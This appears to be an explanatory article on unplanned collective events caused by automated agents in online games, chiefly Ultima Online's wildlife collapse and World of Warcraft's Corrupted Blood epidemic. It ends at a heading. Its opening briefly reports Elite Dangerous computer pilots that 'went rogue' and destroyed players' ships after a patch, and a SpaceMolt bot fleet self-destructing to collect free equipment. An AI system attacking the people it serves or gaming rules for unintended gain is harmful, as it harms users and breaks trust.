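# Unplanned large-scale behaviour of automated agents in multiplayer online games

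## What counts as an unplanned collective event in an online game?

An unplanned collective event in an online game is a large-scale effect that nobody designed and that automated agents help cause. An automated agent is any program that acts in the game without a person choosing each action. In Ultima Online, a fantasy game that opened in 1997, a simulated population of wild animals collapsed after players arrived in large numbers. In September 2005, players' pets carried a disease out of the one World of Warcraft dungeon its designers had meant it for. The disease kept people away from the game's capital cities, as Reiner recounts in *Electrifying Emergent Stories From Online Worlds!* (2020). In 2016, after an update to the space game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled pilots began destroying players' ships with extremely powerful weapons. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 38* describes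 this as a case of an AI system that "went rogue".

### How an online game runs

In most online games, the company's server holds the official state of the world, including each character's position, possessions and health. Each player's machine runs a client, a program that draws the picture and sends commands to the server. What the client shows can differ from the server's record. SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026), a post by the developers of a space-trading game, describes commands to jump between star systems that succeed on the server while the client reports a failure.

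The server usually advances the world in steps, called ticks. At each tick it takes the commands that have arrived, applies the game's rules to them and to the characters the server controls, and computes the new state of the world. Action games run many ticks a second, while SpaceMolt runs one every ten seconds.

A persistent world keeps running when any one player leaves, so changes accumulate. If someone shoots a deer on Monday, it is still missing on Tuesday unless some rule replaces it. An instance is a private copy of a game area for one group, which developers mean to seal off from everyone else. The dungeon in the World of Warcraft epidemic was an instance. A patch is a change that developers release to a game already in use, and it can start or end an unplanned event. Some games change very quickly. For example, SpaceMolt's developers had released 685 versions of their server by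 20 March 2026.

Automated agents come in several kinds. A non-player character, or NPC, is a character that the game controls, such as a shopkeeper, guard, wolf or enemy pilot. A bot is either a program that plays a player's character, often to collect money while the player does something else, or an automated character made by users. Most NPCs and bots are scripted, meaning that they follow rules a person wrote. A learned agent develops its behaviour by playing over and over in training, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. A language-model agent sends a description of its situation to a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, and acts on the reply. SpaceMolt, a game exclusively for AI agents, opened on 31 January 2026, according to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026).

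These labels overlap, because "NPC" and "bot" describe who controls a character, while "scripted" and "learned" describe how it chooses its actions. *Dispatches from the Void*, the news page of the game SpaceMolt, includes some cases that are hard to label. One session of the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for a fleet of 154 ships and now flies all of them. Another operator runs about 200 agents through a single stationary hub bot and trusts none of them to plan. So when someone reports that "an AI" did something in a game, the cause may be a model's choice at that moment or a loop in a script that a model wrote earlier.

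### Three tests

An event in an online game counts as an unplanned collective event if it meets three conditions. First, it would not have happened, or would have been far smaller, if the automated agents had not acted. Second, it arises among many agents or players and changes something like a city, a population or a market. Third, no developer wrote it into the game, and no player or bot owner planned the whole event and carried it out.

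Many famous stories don't qualify. On 10 December 2016, more than 5,700 players of the space game EVE Online fought for seven hours over a giant station and destroyed it, losing over 2,000 ships. The scale was enormous, but people flew the ships and had gathered for the fight. A massacre in the shooting game Fortnite, which Reiner also describes, doesn't qualify either. In June 2018, 48 players were dancing on a tower they had built to watch a rocket launch when another player deliberately knocked out the ramp that held it up, and they fell to their deaths.

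Bot participation also doesn't make an event unplanned, because the bots' owner may have planned it. In SpaceMolt, a fleet of more than 100 mining and trading bots worked for days across the game's five empires, and then dozens of them blew themselves up in coordinated waves at one location. This looked inexplicable until the SpaceMolt developers worked out that the owner was deliberately destroying the ships to collect the free equipment that came with each replacement.

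The behaviour of villagers in Minecraft is a borderline case. After an update, villagers, who had mostly kept to themselves, began to walk into players' houses and sleep in their beds. Players built staircases in front of their doors, which villagers had trouble climbing, and dragged intruders out with fishing rods until the developers patched the game. Automated agents clearly caused the event, and nothing in Reiner's account suggests that anyone wanted it. Whether it was collective is less clear, and on a strict reading of the test it fails. If each villager looked for a bed regardless of what the others did, a hundred invaded houses would only be repeated instances of the same fault. The case would be much stronger if villagers had competed for beds and driven one another from house to house.

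### Emergence, and why surprise is not enough

People who write about games tend to call such events "emergent", a word with several meanings. In *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, Soler-Adillon separates two ideas that often appear together: self-organisation, where many local interactions produce a pattern that no participant intends, and novelty, where a familiar system shows a new behaviour. The definition most relevant to games comes from philosophy.

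*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes a system S made of small parts, which may come and go. The states of the parts are S's microstates. Its macrostates, such as the number of wolves in a forest, are properties that consist wholly of those microstates, usually by averaging over them. A microdynamic D governs how the microstates change over time. A macrostate P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying D step after step and seeing whether P turns up. The external conditions are the starting state, any parts that enter or leave, and the outcome of each chance event if D involves chance. In a game, D is the set of rules that the server runs at each tick, and the external conditions include the players' commands and the random rolls.

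Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. The "glider", a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so its position after a million steps is easy to calculate. The "R pentomino" also starts with five cells, but it spreads irregularly, leaving debris and producing gliders in no evident order. The only known way to find out whether it would grow without limit was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. On Bedau's account, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to work through those steps, and his criterion does not depend on what anyone knows or expects.

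Strong emergence, as Chalmers (2002) defines it in *Varieties of Emergence*, covers phenomena that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from the facts at the lower level. He finds one clear example, consciousness. Bedau criticises a version in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no flourishing research that uses it. The concept is not needed to explain events in games either, because every animal, disease and weapon in them changes according to code. With a complete log of the starting state, the commands and the random rolls, a developer could in principle replay any event. Juul (2002), in *The Open and the Closed*, also finds it very hard to believe that what happens in a game is something above its rules.

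Developers often call behaviour "emergent" simply because they did not foresee it. Stolk (2013), in *Emergent Behaviour*, uses the word this way. His example is a human opponent in his own combat game who found Stolk's buggy overturned and pushed it upright before shooting it. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, make surprise part of a formal test. The test has three conditions: a designer describes the local interactions in one language, an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system in another, and the link between the two is not obvious to the observer. Ronald and Sipper concede that people are easily surprised, so they ask how hard it is to remove the surprise.

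Even with that refinement, surprise depends on the observer. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues point out in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* that two observers with different knowledge would classify the same event differently. Juul gives an example from Deus Ex, where players found that they could scale a wall by sticking a mine to it, standing on the mine, and sticking another one higher up. One of the designers cited this as unwanted emergence, yet anyone who knows that mines stick to walls and bear a person's weight can quickly work it out without a simulation. Conversely, a weather forecaster needs a simulation to predict rain but is not surprised when it falls. The test above is therefore based on whether anybody designed an event, not whether anybody foresaw it, since a team may know about a risk and release the game anyway.

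Some critics think Bedau's definition is really about what people know. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, calls weak emergence "just a reflection of ignorance", and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a similar objection from Wilson in 2013. Bedau answers that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. That seems logically right, but in practice it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists. Even for the R pentomino, Bedau writes only that nobody knows of one. For a commercial game with hundreds of rules and secret code, "weakly emergent" is a reasonable guess at best.

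### When sound rules go wrong together

In an invented example, the guards of a town in a fantasy game follow two rules. A guard attacks anyone who hurts a townsperson, and a guard's wide halberd swing also hits anyone standing next to the target.

Neither rule causes a spreading fight on its own. If blows hit only their target, a thief stabs a baker, the guards kill the thief and the fighting ends. If blows can hit bystanders but guards fight only monsters at the gate, a bystander occasionally gets hurt and nothing follows. With both rules in a crowded market, a guard swings at the thief who stabbed the baker and also hits a fruit seller. A second guard then attacks the first for hurting a townsperson, and her swing hits a man at the well, which brings in a third guard. The fighting can continue even after the thief is dead.

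How far the brawl spreads depends on the crowd, so a tester who tries the rules in an empty street will find nothing wrong. The brawl dies out if each fighting guard draws in fewer than one other on average, but tends to grow until the town runs short of guards if the average is above one.

A rule interaction is an effect that appears only when two or more rules, each working as written, act together. Juul coined the term for games and applied it to effects so simple that they are "not really emergence". Guards fighting guards is a rule interaction even in his narrow sense, since a careful reader of the two rules could predict it on paper. The number of guards still standing at nightfall, however, depends on where hundreds of characters are at each tick, and could probably be found only by running a simulation.

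The brawl might be called emergent, or just a bug. In *Emergence*, an essay on his website Erasmatazz, the game designer Chris Crawford writes that a system whose behaviour its designer did not anticipate is "buggy, not emergent", and that if his car steered left when he tried to go right, he would take it to the repair shop. In his view, emergence happens when designers write rules more abstract than they understand, and so run into cases they never considered.

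Kopetz and colleagues count deadlock, a notorious kind of software bug, as emergent. They describe a seat-reservation program with two types of process. One type locks the payment record and then the seat record, while the other locks them in the reverse order. Any number of processes of a single type can run together without trouble. But if both types run together, eventually one process holds the payment record and waits for the seat record while another does the opposite, and both wait for ever. Kopetz and colleagues consider this emergent because halting for ever is a new property, which no process has when it runs alone. Rushby is more hesitant. He describes systems that fail even though every component behaves correctly, because one component disturbs an interaction between two others that nobody thought it could affect. On whether such failures are emergent or merely unexpected, he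 answers "probably the latter", though he thinks it may be useful to treat them as a separate kind.

Much of this dispute goes away once "bug" and "emergent" are defined separately. "Bug" means that the makers did not want the result, while "emergent" describes how the result arose from the parts. A developer who types 1,000 instead of 100 for a sword's damage has made a bug that involves no interaction. Deadlock and the brawl in the market are both bugs that arise from interaction. A game event can therefore pass all three tests and still be a defect that a one-line patch removes.

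### How the cases become known

Outsiders learn about these events mostly from developers' later accounts, the press, and players' memories and recordings. Server data is seldom made public. Reiner notes that such moments often occur in a single match or copy of a world and are known because players recorded them. May (2025), in *Emergent Ecological Dynamics in Videogames*, similarly notes that unintended ecologies in games appear briefly during play and are preserved in what players make and write about them.

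The database entry on Elite Dangerous is a typical result of this. It rests on 11 reports, all press or web articles, but most retell the same news, so the entry has far fewer than 11 independent sources. At least two are later round-ups, with titles such as "Top 10 AI failures of 2016". The entry gives two different dates for the incident, 26 May and 2 June 2016. Several headlines and openings mention Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, although one article quotes a Frontier Developments employee who jokingly ruled out a Skynet-style uprising.

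SpaceMolt is better documented than most. Its developers take their core figures, such as player counts and forum data, directly from the game. The anecdotes are less reliable. They come from automated daily summaries, chat logs and forum posts, and the developers used a language model to write the post that reports them. The developers say they cannot guarantee every detail. Gizmodo's *Players of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* repeated the best stories, with a dry remark about the developers' gift for headlines. It also mentioned that human owners fill the game's chat channel with complaints that their agents forget to refuel.

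All these channels are more likely to record memorable events, such as a plague that empties a capital city, than a slow drift in the price of iron. A fault that developers patch before anyone films it may leave no public trace. The known cases therefore do not show how often such events happen, and they are probably more dramatic than the unrecorded ones.

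## Why did Ultima Online's simulated wildlife collapse?

People who built Ultima Online disagree about why its wildlife disappeared. Richard Garriott, who created the game, says that players killed animals faster than the game could replace them. Raph Koster, the original lead designer, says that players stored so many goods made from dead animals that the game ran out of material for new animals.

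### Animals as bundles of resources

In many earlier text-based online worlds, players made things by following recipes that named exact items. If a designer added a new kind of wood, someone had to update every recipe that used wood. Koster (2006), in *UO's resource system*, describes an alternative that he and his wife Kristen worked out on a long car journey in early 1995. They would label each object with its materials, so the game only had to check whether something contained wood. They sent this design to Origin Systems, the studio behind Ultima Online, with their job applications. On their first day, Koster recalls, a colleague explained the game to them using their own example.

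The team called the labels resources. Some were ordinary materials, such as METAL, WOOD, MEAT, GRASS and FUR, while others were more abstract, such as MAGIC. For each resource in an object, the server stored the current amount, the maximum and how fast it grew back, if it did. The FRUIT on an apple tree grew back after someone picked it, but the FUR on a rabbit did not.

Most of the landscape was only a picture and could not store anything. According to Koster's *UO's resource system, part 2*, the programmers therefore placed an invisible object in every block of eight by eight map tiles. This object checked which pictures the block contained and supplied the matching resources, so a block of plain meadow supplied 64 tiles' worth of GRASS. As a side effect, someone who chopped at one tree drew on the whole block and could use up the neighbouring trees as well.

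The animals and monsters were scripted agents with three kinds of need, which they met in a fixed order. A hungry creature searched for anything that contained a resource on its FOOD list, killed it if it was alive, and ate. A creature with a full stomach looked for SHELTER, or went home if it already had one. If it was both full and sheltered, it turned to its DESIRES. It carried things it liked back to its home, or stayed near them if they were too big to carry. Some creatures also had an aversion, which made them keep away from a resource. Koster compares this order to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory in psychology that places bodily needs before all others. He gives three examples:

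| Creature | Contains | Eats | Shelters in | Seeks or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | MEAT and a little FUR | GRASS, FLOWER and VEGETABLE, in small bites | GRASS or BUSH | Avoids CARNIVOREMEAT |
| Wolf | CARNIVOREMEAT and some FUR | MEAT, in medium bites | TREE or CAVE | Avoids CARNIVOREMEAT |
| Dragon | SCALES and a huge amount of CARNIVOREMEAT | MEAT and CARNIVOREMEAT, in big bites | MOUNTAIN or CAVE | Seeks GOLD, GEM and MAGIC |

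Wolves hunted rabbits without needing a specific rule to do so, because rabbits contained MEAT and wolves ate it. Wolves contained CARNIVOREMEAT, which was not on their food list, so they had no reason to eat one another. Dragons would eat both MEAT and CARNIVOREMEAT.

Bite size determined which prey a creature would attack. A deer was too large for a single wolf, but wolves in a pack added their bites together. If a wolf's bite covered 10 units of meat and a deer contained 30, to use invented numbers, wolves would attack the deer only in a pack of three or more. Bite size also set a minimum size for prey, so a dragon ignored rabbits.

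These rules were meant to produce a chain of events that press coverage made famous before the game's release. If players killed too many rabbits, the wolves would go hungry. Some wolves would die, and others would band together to hunt deer or players. With the deer gone, the dragon would find no food near its lair and would search farther and farther away until it reached a village. Players could then help the villagers by killing the dragon or by herding deer towards its cave.

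### The alpha test and the killer rabbits

The team first tried the system in the alpha test, an early trial of a rough version of the game. The alpha server could hold about 250 people at once, according to *The Making of Ultima Online*, a digest of Koster's recollections on the fan site Ultima Codex. Much of the design worked. Wolves hunted deer and rabbits, and orcs killed players for gold hidden in their backpacks. Koster is not sure whether wolves hunted in packs yet, and he doubts that the rules for lairs ever fully worked.

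The alpha also produced powerful rabbits, which nobody had planned. Animals gained skill from fighting, just as players did. A rabbit that escaped a player's attack became slightly stronger, and some escaped often enough to become formidable. Koster watched them kill whole packs of wolves, along with new players who had mistaken them for easy prey, and he has also said that they could beat advanced players. The developers were delighted and quoted Monty Python to one another.

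The killer rabbits came from a fairly simple rule interaction. Letting characters improve through fighting is harmless if the rule applies to players, or to monsters that seldom survive a fight, but rabbits were common and beginners often attacked them without killing them, so the survivors grew stronger. Koster told the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert that some wolves also became too dangerous for any single player, because the team had set no upper limit on their improvement, and players formed hunting parties to deal with them. Ultima Codex's *Pimps and Dragons* (2014) reprints long extracts from Kolbert's May 2001 article in The New Yorker.

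In practice, however, the hungry dragon never reached a village, because creatures could search only about one screen's distance around them and struggled to find their way even that far.

Koster has said that the first version worked as expected in the alpha test, and that the second version, which the team tried to get running for the later beta test, failed. The two versions created animals in different ways. As he remembers it, the alpha did not yet include the fixed supply of resources that later ran out. The alpha therefore showed that wolves could hunt rabbits in a world of a few hundred people, but it did not test whether the supply would last.

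### How stored shirts stopped the sheep

In the second version, the server created new animals from a fixed stock of resources, which the developers called a bank. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999), written by a research fellow at Origin, describes how this worked. To create a rabbit, the server might take two units of fur and one of meat out of the bank. Those units returned when the rabbit's remains, or anything made from them, left the world. Swords, for example, wore out, and items left on the ground vanished within minutes. In this closed loop, the total never changed, and material had to return to the bank before the game could use it again. The designers chose this system to prevent the inflation that had troubled earlier online worlds.

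Players did not return the material they used. Characters got better at tailoring by doing it, so players made huge numbers of shirts that nobody needed. Many used macros, programs that repeat a recorded series of mouse movements and clicks, which turned their characters into simple bots. The shopkeepers, NPCs that simulated supply and demand, soon had piles of unsold shirts and refused to buy more. Some players reported the refusals as a bug. Others kept what they made, and the designers liked to tell of a character with more than 10,000 identical shirts in his house.

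The wool in a stored shirt could not become part of a new sheep. Koster adds that the game ran short of FUR and similar materials, which players kept, rather than MEAT. An animal needed all of its ingredients, so a shortage of one stopped it from appearing, however much meat was in the bank.

In an invented example, a bank holds 1,000 units of wool, each new sheep uses 10 units, and players kill 20 sheep an hour. The server replaces every dead sheep, which takes 200 units an hour out of the bank. Players store 90% of the wool they collect, and the other 20 units an hour go back into the bank. The bank therefore loses 180 units an hour and is empty in just over five and a half hours.

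After that, players kill the remaining sheep, and the server can create new ones only from the wool that comes back. From 20 dead sheep it gets 20 units, enough for two new sheep. When players kill those two, it gets back 2 units, a fifth of what one sheep needs. The flock shrinks to almost nothing even though every rule works as written.

The speed of hunting affects only how long the bank takes to empty. If players kill 40 sheep an hour, it lasts just under three hours, and if they kill 10, it lasts about eleven. Doubling the bank to 2,000 units would delay this by only five and a half hours at 20 sheep an hour. But if players stored no wool, the bank would stay near 1,000 units however many sheep they killed, apart from a delay while the shirts wore out.

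According to Simpson, the developers first responded to the shortage by adding more resources to the bank, but these always ended up in players' stores and stayed there. Fewer creatures appeared, so there was less of the treasure they carried. The world became boring, and players complained loudly.

In this simplified form, the collapse isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because we can calculate when the bank will be empty with a single division. The hard part was guessing how much players would keep.

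### Opening the loop

The obvious remedy was to return more material to the system, for example by making goods wear out faster. The team also considered taxes and maintenance fees for houses. Simpson writes that players strongly resisted any rule that took away their belongings, and that many of the proposed charges felt too much like real life. After some smaller changes, such as limits on how many objects a house could hold, the designers gave up on the closed loop.

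They replaced it with what is now called a faucet-drain economy. The game creates new resources at a roughly constant rate (the faucet) and destroys whatever players use up or throw away (the drain). The two no longer depend on each other. In the invented example, a faucet of 200 units of wool an hour provides 20 new sheep an hour indefinitely, however much players keep in their houses.

However, the hoard keeps growing by 180 units an hour, or 4,320 a day, and the server has to keep a record of every stored shirt. Simpson noted in 1999 that the server's backup files were still getting larger and that the designers would eventually need better drains. Two years later, Kolbert reported that the new supply had ended the extinctions but that hoarding continued and was slowing the servers down.

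The supply of gold was also a closed loop that the team later opened. Koster's *The evolution of UO's economy* attributes the closed loop's failure to crafters spending their gold on materials for practice. The gold went to the players who gathered those materials, then to hoarders, who kept it. Gold also had a separate problem with counterfeiting and inflation.

The final replacement for animals was a system of invisible boxes on the map, each with a list of creatures to create. The boxes did not use the resource bank. The resource values remained in the game because crafting and harvesting still used them. In *UO's resource system, part 3*, Koster (2006) calls closed loops "basically a mistake". He thinks real resources are practically unlimited in most situations, and that the interesting kind of scarcity is local.

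A comment below one of Koster's posts suggests that a less drastic repair might have been possible. The commenter had worked on fan-run versions of Ultima Online and described a German one, Siebenwind, where animal numbers depended on resources and the ratio of predators to prey. Players almost wiped out the rabbits at first and begged for more, but the staff told them to wait. After about three months, players were strong enough to hunt bigger animals and the system stabilised. Some wolves always remained, even if all the rabbits were dead. This is one person's memory of a smaller world, so it doesn't show that waiting would have saved the original.

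### Why the team switched off the animals' behaviour

While the bank was emptying, the developers were also removing the rules that made animals hunt and look for shelter. Koster attributes this mainly to the amount of computation the rules required. Each creature repeatedly searched the area around it for things it needed, then had to find a path around obstacles to whatever it had found. A creature that looks ten times as far has to check a hundred times as much ground, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. Koster mentions in a reply to a reader that the life simulation The Sims later reduced this computation by having objects broadcast what they offer to nearby characters, so the characters don't have to keep searching.

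Between the two tests, Origin also rewrote the server to hold many more players, 2,500 to 3,000 at once on each shard (a separate copy of the whole world). Koster remembers a programmer showing him a bear that was meant to look for honey. The bear took several minutes to find honey that was on the same screen.

The team first made creatures search less often, then put every creature to "sleep" when no player was nearby. Koster says this second change alone ruined the larger ecology. A sleeping wolf does not eat deer, so the deer in a forest without players never run out, and a dragon never has to look elsewhere for food.

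Some of Koster's colleagues also thought the whole system was a waste of effort, and one of them took charge of building it for the beta. Koster says that this engineer disliked the system and didn't really understand it, and that features which had worked in the alpha stopped working. Other colleagues wanted certain monsters to be dangerous at all times, and overruled the original plan for creatures to attack only out of hunger or greed. This is Koster's side of an old disagreement, and he does not name the engineer. The computing problem would probably have been serious anyway, given the tenfold increase in players per server.

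If the animals' hunting behaviour was mostly gone by the time the game opened, the collapse happened because the server ran out of an ingredient, and predators and prey had little to do with it. That would also make the event a less clear example of what automated agents can do together, because the sheep and rabbits did little except get killed. The more important automated agents were probably the macros that made unwanted shirts, though it isn't known how many shirts they made.

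### Which account is right?

The best-known account is Garriott's interview with the technology site Ars Technica, which Ultima Codex's *War Stories* (2018) summarises under a headline saying that no one saw the ecology. In the transcript on VoiceTube, he explains that the team expected players to leave deer and rabbits alone, because carnivores attacked players and had more valuable pelts. Instead, players killed everything they saw. GameBanshee's *War Stories* quotes him comparing them to "a swarm of ants". He says the team spent months making the animals less valuable or creating them faster, but could not keep up and finally removed the code. Starr Long, the associate producer, has told much the same story.

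Koster wrote *Did players destroy the UO ecology?* after another site turned an interview with Garriott into an article. He separates two events that the article had merged. The team disabled the animals' behaviour because searching and pathfinding took too much computation. The population collapsed because players hoarded wool and emptied the bank. Koster considers the interview more accurate than the article, but says Garriott misremembers some details.

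Koster's emphasis has changed over the years. In the 2001 New Yorker article, he said the creatures were extinct by early October 1997, a week or two after the game opened, "because people had hunted them out completely". The same article gives hoarding as the reason the supply did not recover, so he had both causes in mind then.

Simpson's paper is closer to the events than most of the other accounts, and it supports the hoarding explanation. Simpson thanks Koster and Long for their help, so the paper isn't independent confirmation. It contains no measurements of how resources moved through the game. Simpson lists code to track those flows as a goal for future research and says it would help verify his theories. One designer told him that counterfeiting had made it impossible to know how well the original economic simulation worked.

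Even so, the two explanations are mostly compatible. Players had to kill a sheep before they could hoard its wool, and far more players arrived than the original design allowed for. Koster recalls an early forecast of about 30,000 copies over the game's lifetime. *The Rise of POMG, Part 4* (2024), a history of the game's launch, reports that the game sold 38,000 in three weeks and opened with only three shards. Hunting on that scale would have emptied the meadows for a while under any system, but hoarding explains why the animals did not come back.

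Garriott's account of the attempted repairs also makes sense if the bank was the problem, because creating animals faster does not help when the material for them is running out. In the invented example, if the server creates 100 sheep an hour and players kill them all, the bank is empty in little more than an hour. To the developers, this would have looked as though players were killing animals faster than the game could ever supply them. The later history also supports the hoarding explanation, since a steady supply from outside the loop ended the extinctions although players were no less eager to hunt.

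The accounts conflict more seriously over dates. Koster says the team removed the ecology during the beta test, while Garriott says the team struggled with it for months after the game opened. They may be talking about different parts of the ecology. If the team removed the animals' behaviour during the beta but kept the closed bank into the first months of the live game, both could be largely right, and the extinctions of October 1997 would fit. No account states this sequence outright.

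Garriott's claim that players never knew about the ecology is harder to defend. The official strategy guide, published with the game, listed how much meat, hide and feathers each creature contained. Players who commented on Koster's posts remembered wolves attacking deer during the beta, and an eagle fighting a deer in the forests of the early game. But Koster concedes that a player who met a dragon at the village gate could not have told whether it had come because the deer were gone or because the server had put it there at random.

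## How did one spell become an epidemic in World of Warcraft?

Corrupted Blood was a contagious spell that Blizzard Entertainment added to World of Warcraft on 13 September 2005 for a single fight. Within hours it was killing characters in the game's largest cities. Players helped it spread by storing infected pets, which upset the designers' plans much as storing shirts had in Ultima Online.

### A spell for one fight

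The fight took place in Zul'Gurub, an instance for groups of 20 powerful characters. Their final opponent was Hakkar, a scripted NPC in the form of a giant winged serpent. Engadget's *WoW Archivist* (2011) explains that Hakkar periodically stunned the whole group and drained its blood to heal himself. PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, which draws on interviews with Blizzard's engineers, reports that players defended themselves by catching Corrupted Blood on purpose, so that Hakkar infected himself when he drank their blood.

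The spell spread to allies who stood nearby. PC Gamer later put the damage at 263 to 337 points of health every two seconds, and Meyer's *20 years ago* gives the duration as ten seconds. That makes five hits, or roughly 1,300 to 1,700 points in all. Characters at level 60, then the highest level, could survive this, but beginners could not. One player walked a level 6 priest into the dwarf city of Ironforge to see what was happening, and the first hit killed her. He described this in a comment on ringbarer's *World of Warcraft is Infectious* (2005), a post on the technology site Slashdot.

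### From the dungeon to the cities

Hunters and warlocks, two of the game's character types, fight alongside a pet. The game penalized players heavily for letting a pet die, so they often dismissed a sick one during a fight. A dismissed pet leaves the world until its owner summons it again. Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) call this a kind of stasis in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, the best-known scientific account of the outbreak.

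Blizzard's engineers told PC Gamer that the server saved a dismissed pet with whatever spells were affecting it, and that no code checked whether the pet was still in Zul'Gurub when its owner summoned it again. The pet therefore came back infected and passed the spell to everyone around it. Jeff Kaplan, then a lead designer, similarly says in GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic* that the team forgot to check a flag that would have limited the spell to the instance.

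The other links in the chain were ordinary features of the game, and most had a good reason to exist.

| Rule | Why it did no harm alone | Who carried the infection |
|---|---|---|
| Hakkar's spell spreads to nearby allies | Only strong characters fought him, in a sealed area | Hakkar cast it; characters and pets passed it on by standing close |
| The server saves a dismissed pet with its spells | A saved spell that does not spread hurts only the pet | A person dismissed and summoned the pet; the pet held the infection |
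| Characters can travel instantly to a city | A healthy traveller brings nothing along | A person |
| Players gather at the bank and the auction house | A crowd is safe if nothing spreads through it | People |
| Guards and shopkeepers are too strong to kill | Murderous players cannot shut down a town | NPCs, without anyone directing them |
| Dead characters come back to life | Death costs players only a little time | People, who returned or revived others |

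Lofgren and Fefferman list instant travel as the first cause, because it let many infected characters reach a city before the spell killed them or wore off. A later PC Gamer article reports that the game removed the spell from characters who left the dungeon, but not from their stored pets, which casts some doubt on this explanation. If so, instant travel contributed at first by letting players carry infected pets to cities. Once the outbreak had begun, it could still spread the infection between cities.

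Anyone who remembered an earlier trick could have predicted the escape. Baron Geddon, another dungeon opponent, cast Living Bomb, a spell that made its victim explode after a short delay. According to commenters on Slashdot, hunters let him cast it on a pet, dismissed the pet, and summoned it later in a crowded trading hall. Blizzard made pets immune to Living Bomb but didn't change the rule that let dismissed pets keep spell effects. Corrupted Blood could therefore escape the same way, and because it was contagious, it could keep spreading after a single Living Bomb would have ended.

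### Why outbreaks did not burn out

Lofgren and Fefferman think the disease might have ended quickly on its own. Weak characters died, others left the cities or stopped playing, and the remaining crowd should have become too thin to keep the infection going. They think it continued because healers revived dead characters, who caught the spell again, and because NPCs in the cities caught it without dying.

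These NPCs were carriers, agents that pass on an effect without being stopped by it. A small calculation shows why carriers matter so much. Suppose that an infected player infects r others on average, and that this takes about a minute. A city also contains m infected guards, each of whom infects b players a minute. If N is the number of new cases in one minute, the number in the next minute is

r × N + m × b

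Without guards, and with r at one half, an outbreak that starts with 64 cases shrinks to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and is over in several minutes. If ten infected guards each infect two players a minute, new cases go from 64 to 52, 46 and 43, and settle at 40 a minute. Even if players stopped infecting one another, the guards would still cause m × b, or 20, new cases a minute, as long as they stayed infected and enough susceptible players stood near them.

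Both conditions could fail. When players abandoned a city, the guards had nobody to infect, and b dropped to zero. PC Gamer describes the plague fading once everyone in a city was dead, then flaring up again as players came back. Guards might also recover. If the spell lasted ten seconds on NPCs too, a shopkeeper standing alone would soon be free of it, while two guards side by side could keep reinfecting each other. None of the accounts measures how long NPCs stayed infected. Returning players who summoned infected pets could also explain the flare-ups, so it is uncertain how much NPCs contributed to them. It is better established that NPCs caught and passed on the spell, because ringbarer's post of 20 September 2005 already mentions town NPCs as a route of infection.

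The calculation also explains why healing did so little. Eoin Winters, a player, told GamesRadar+ that he remembers priests removing the infection from people at the entrance to the city of Stormwind until players from the enemy faction killed the priests. Blizzard Watch also describes improvised clinics, but says that healers could treat only the damage and could not remove the spell. Either way, the patient could catch it again a moment later.

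A plague in another online game, the comic Kingdom of Loathing, shows how much immunity would have helped. *Modeling Epidemic Spread in Synthetic Populations* (Boman and Johansson, 2007) describes how the plague, which was deliberate, spread through chat and messages. A medicine failed to stop it because it cured players only until they chatted with another infected person. The game's makers then let players earn a serum that made them immune, which more or less wiped out the plague in three days.

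### How contagious was it?

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is with the basic reproductive number, R0. Boman and Johansson define it as the average number of people whom one infectious person directly infects over the whole infectious period, in a population where everyone can catch the disease. An outbreak tends to grow if R0 is above one and die out if it is below one.

Lofgren and Fefferman estimate that R0 was about 100 per hour in the capital cities and transport hubs. They base this on the spell's few known properties, citing a page on the game-data website Thottbot. Players nearby caught the spell automatically, so the number infected was apparently limited only by how many stood within range. Lofgren and Fefferman note that the actual value was not public, and they do not show how they reached their estimate.

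The unit is also odd, since R0 counts infections over a whole infectious period and is not normally given per hour. If one character infected 100 others an hour but was contagious for only ten seconds, it would infect about 0.3 others (100 divided by 360), and the outbreak would die out among players. At the same rate, a guard who stayed infected for the full hour would infect 100. Lofgren and Fefferman may have meant something else by the figure, which is best read as a rough guess that the spell spread very fast in a crowd.

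A single average may not be very useful for a game. Boman and Johansson point out that characters differ far more in their resistance to disease than real people do, and that location matters a lot. They recommend simulating each character separately. They also suggest that a developer who wants an entertaining plague should keep R0 very close to one, and judge Corrupted Blood "much too contagious".

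Lofgren and Fefferman also conclude that pets, rather than infected characters, seem to have been the main source of infection. They base this on players' accounts, and thank three players and one group for theirs. They add that nobody had recorded the share of infections from each route, so researchers would have to do so in any future outbreak. Blizzard's engineers independently confirm that pets brought the spell out of the dungeon. It is not known how many of the later infections in the cities came from pets, guards or other players.

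The Israeli epidemiologist Balicer had published a shorter analysis about six months earlier, *Modeling Infectious Diseases Dissemination Through Online Role-Playing Games* (2007), using players' forums and blogs. He names four causes: characters gained no immunity, pets acted as a reservoir, sick characters could teleport, and NPCs formed a large "bystander" population that spread the disease. He compares the pets to ducks, which can carry bird flu without symptoms, and teleporting to the air travel that spread SARS.

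Balicer's list largely agrees with Lofgren and Fefferman's, but he explains the escape differently. He thinks the infection may have passed back and forth between pets and people until the group reached a city, and he does not mention dismissed pets. The engineers' description of the code supports Lofgren and Fefferman on this point.

### What Blizzard tried

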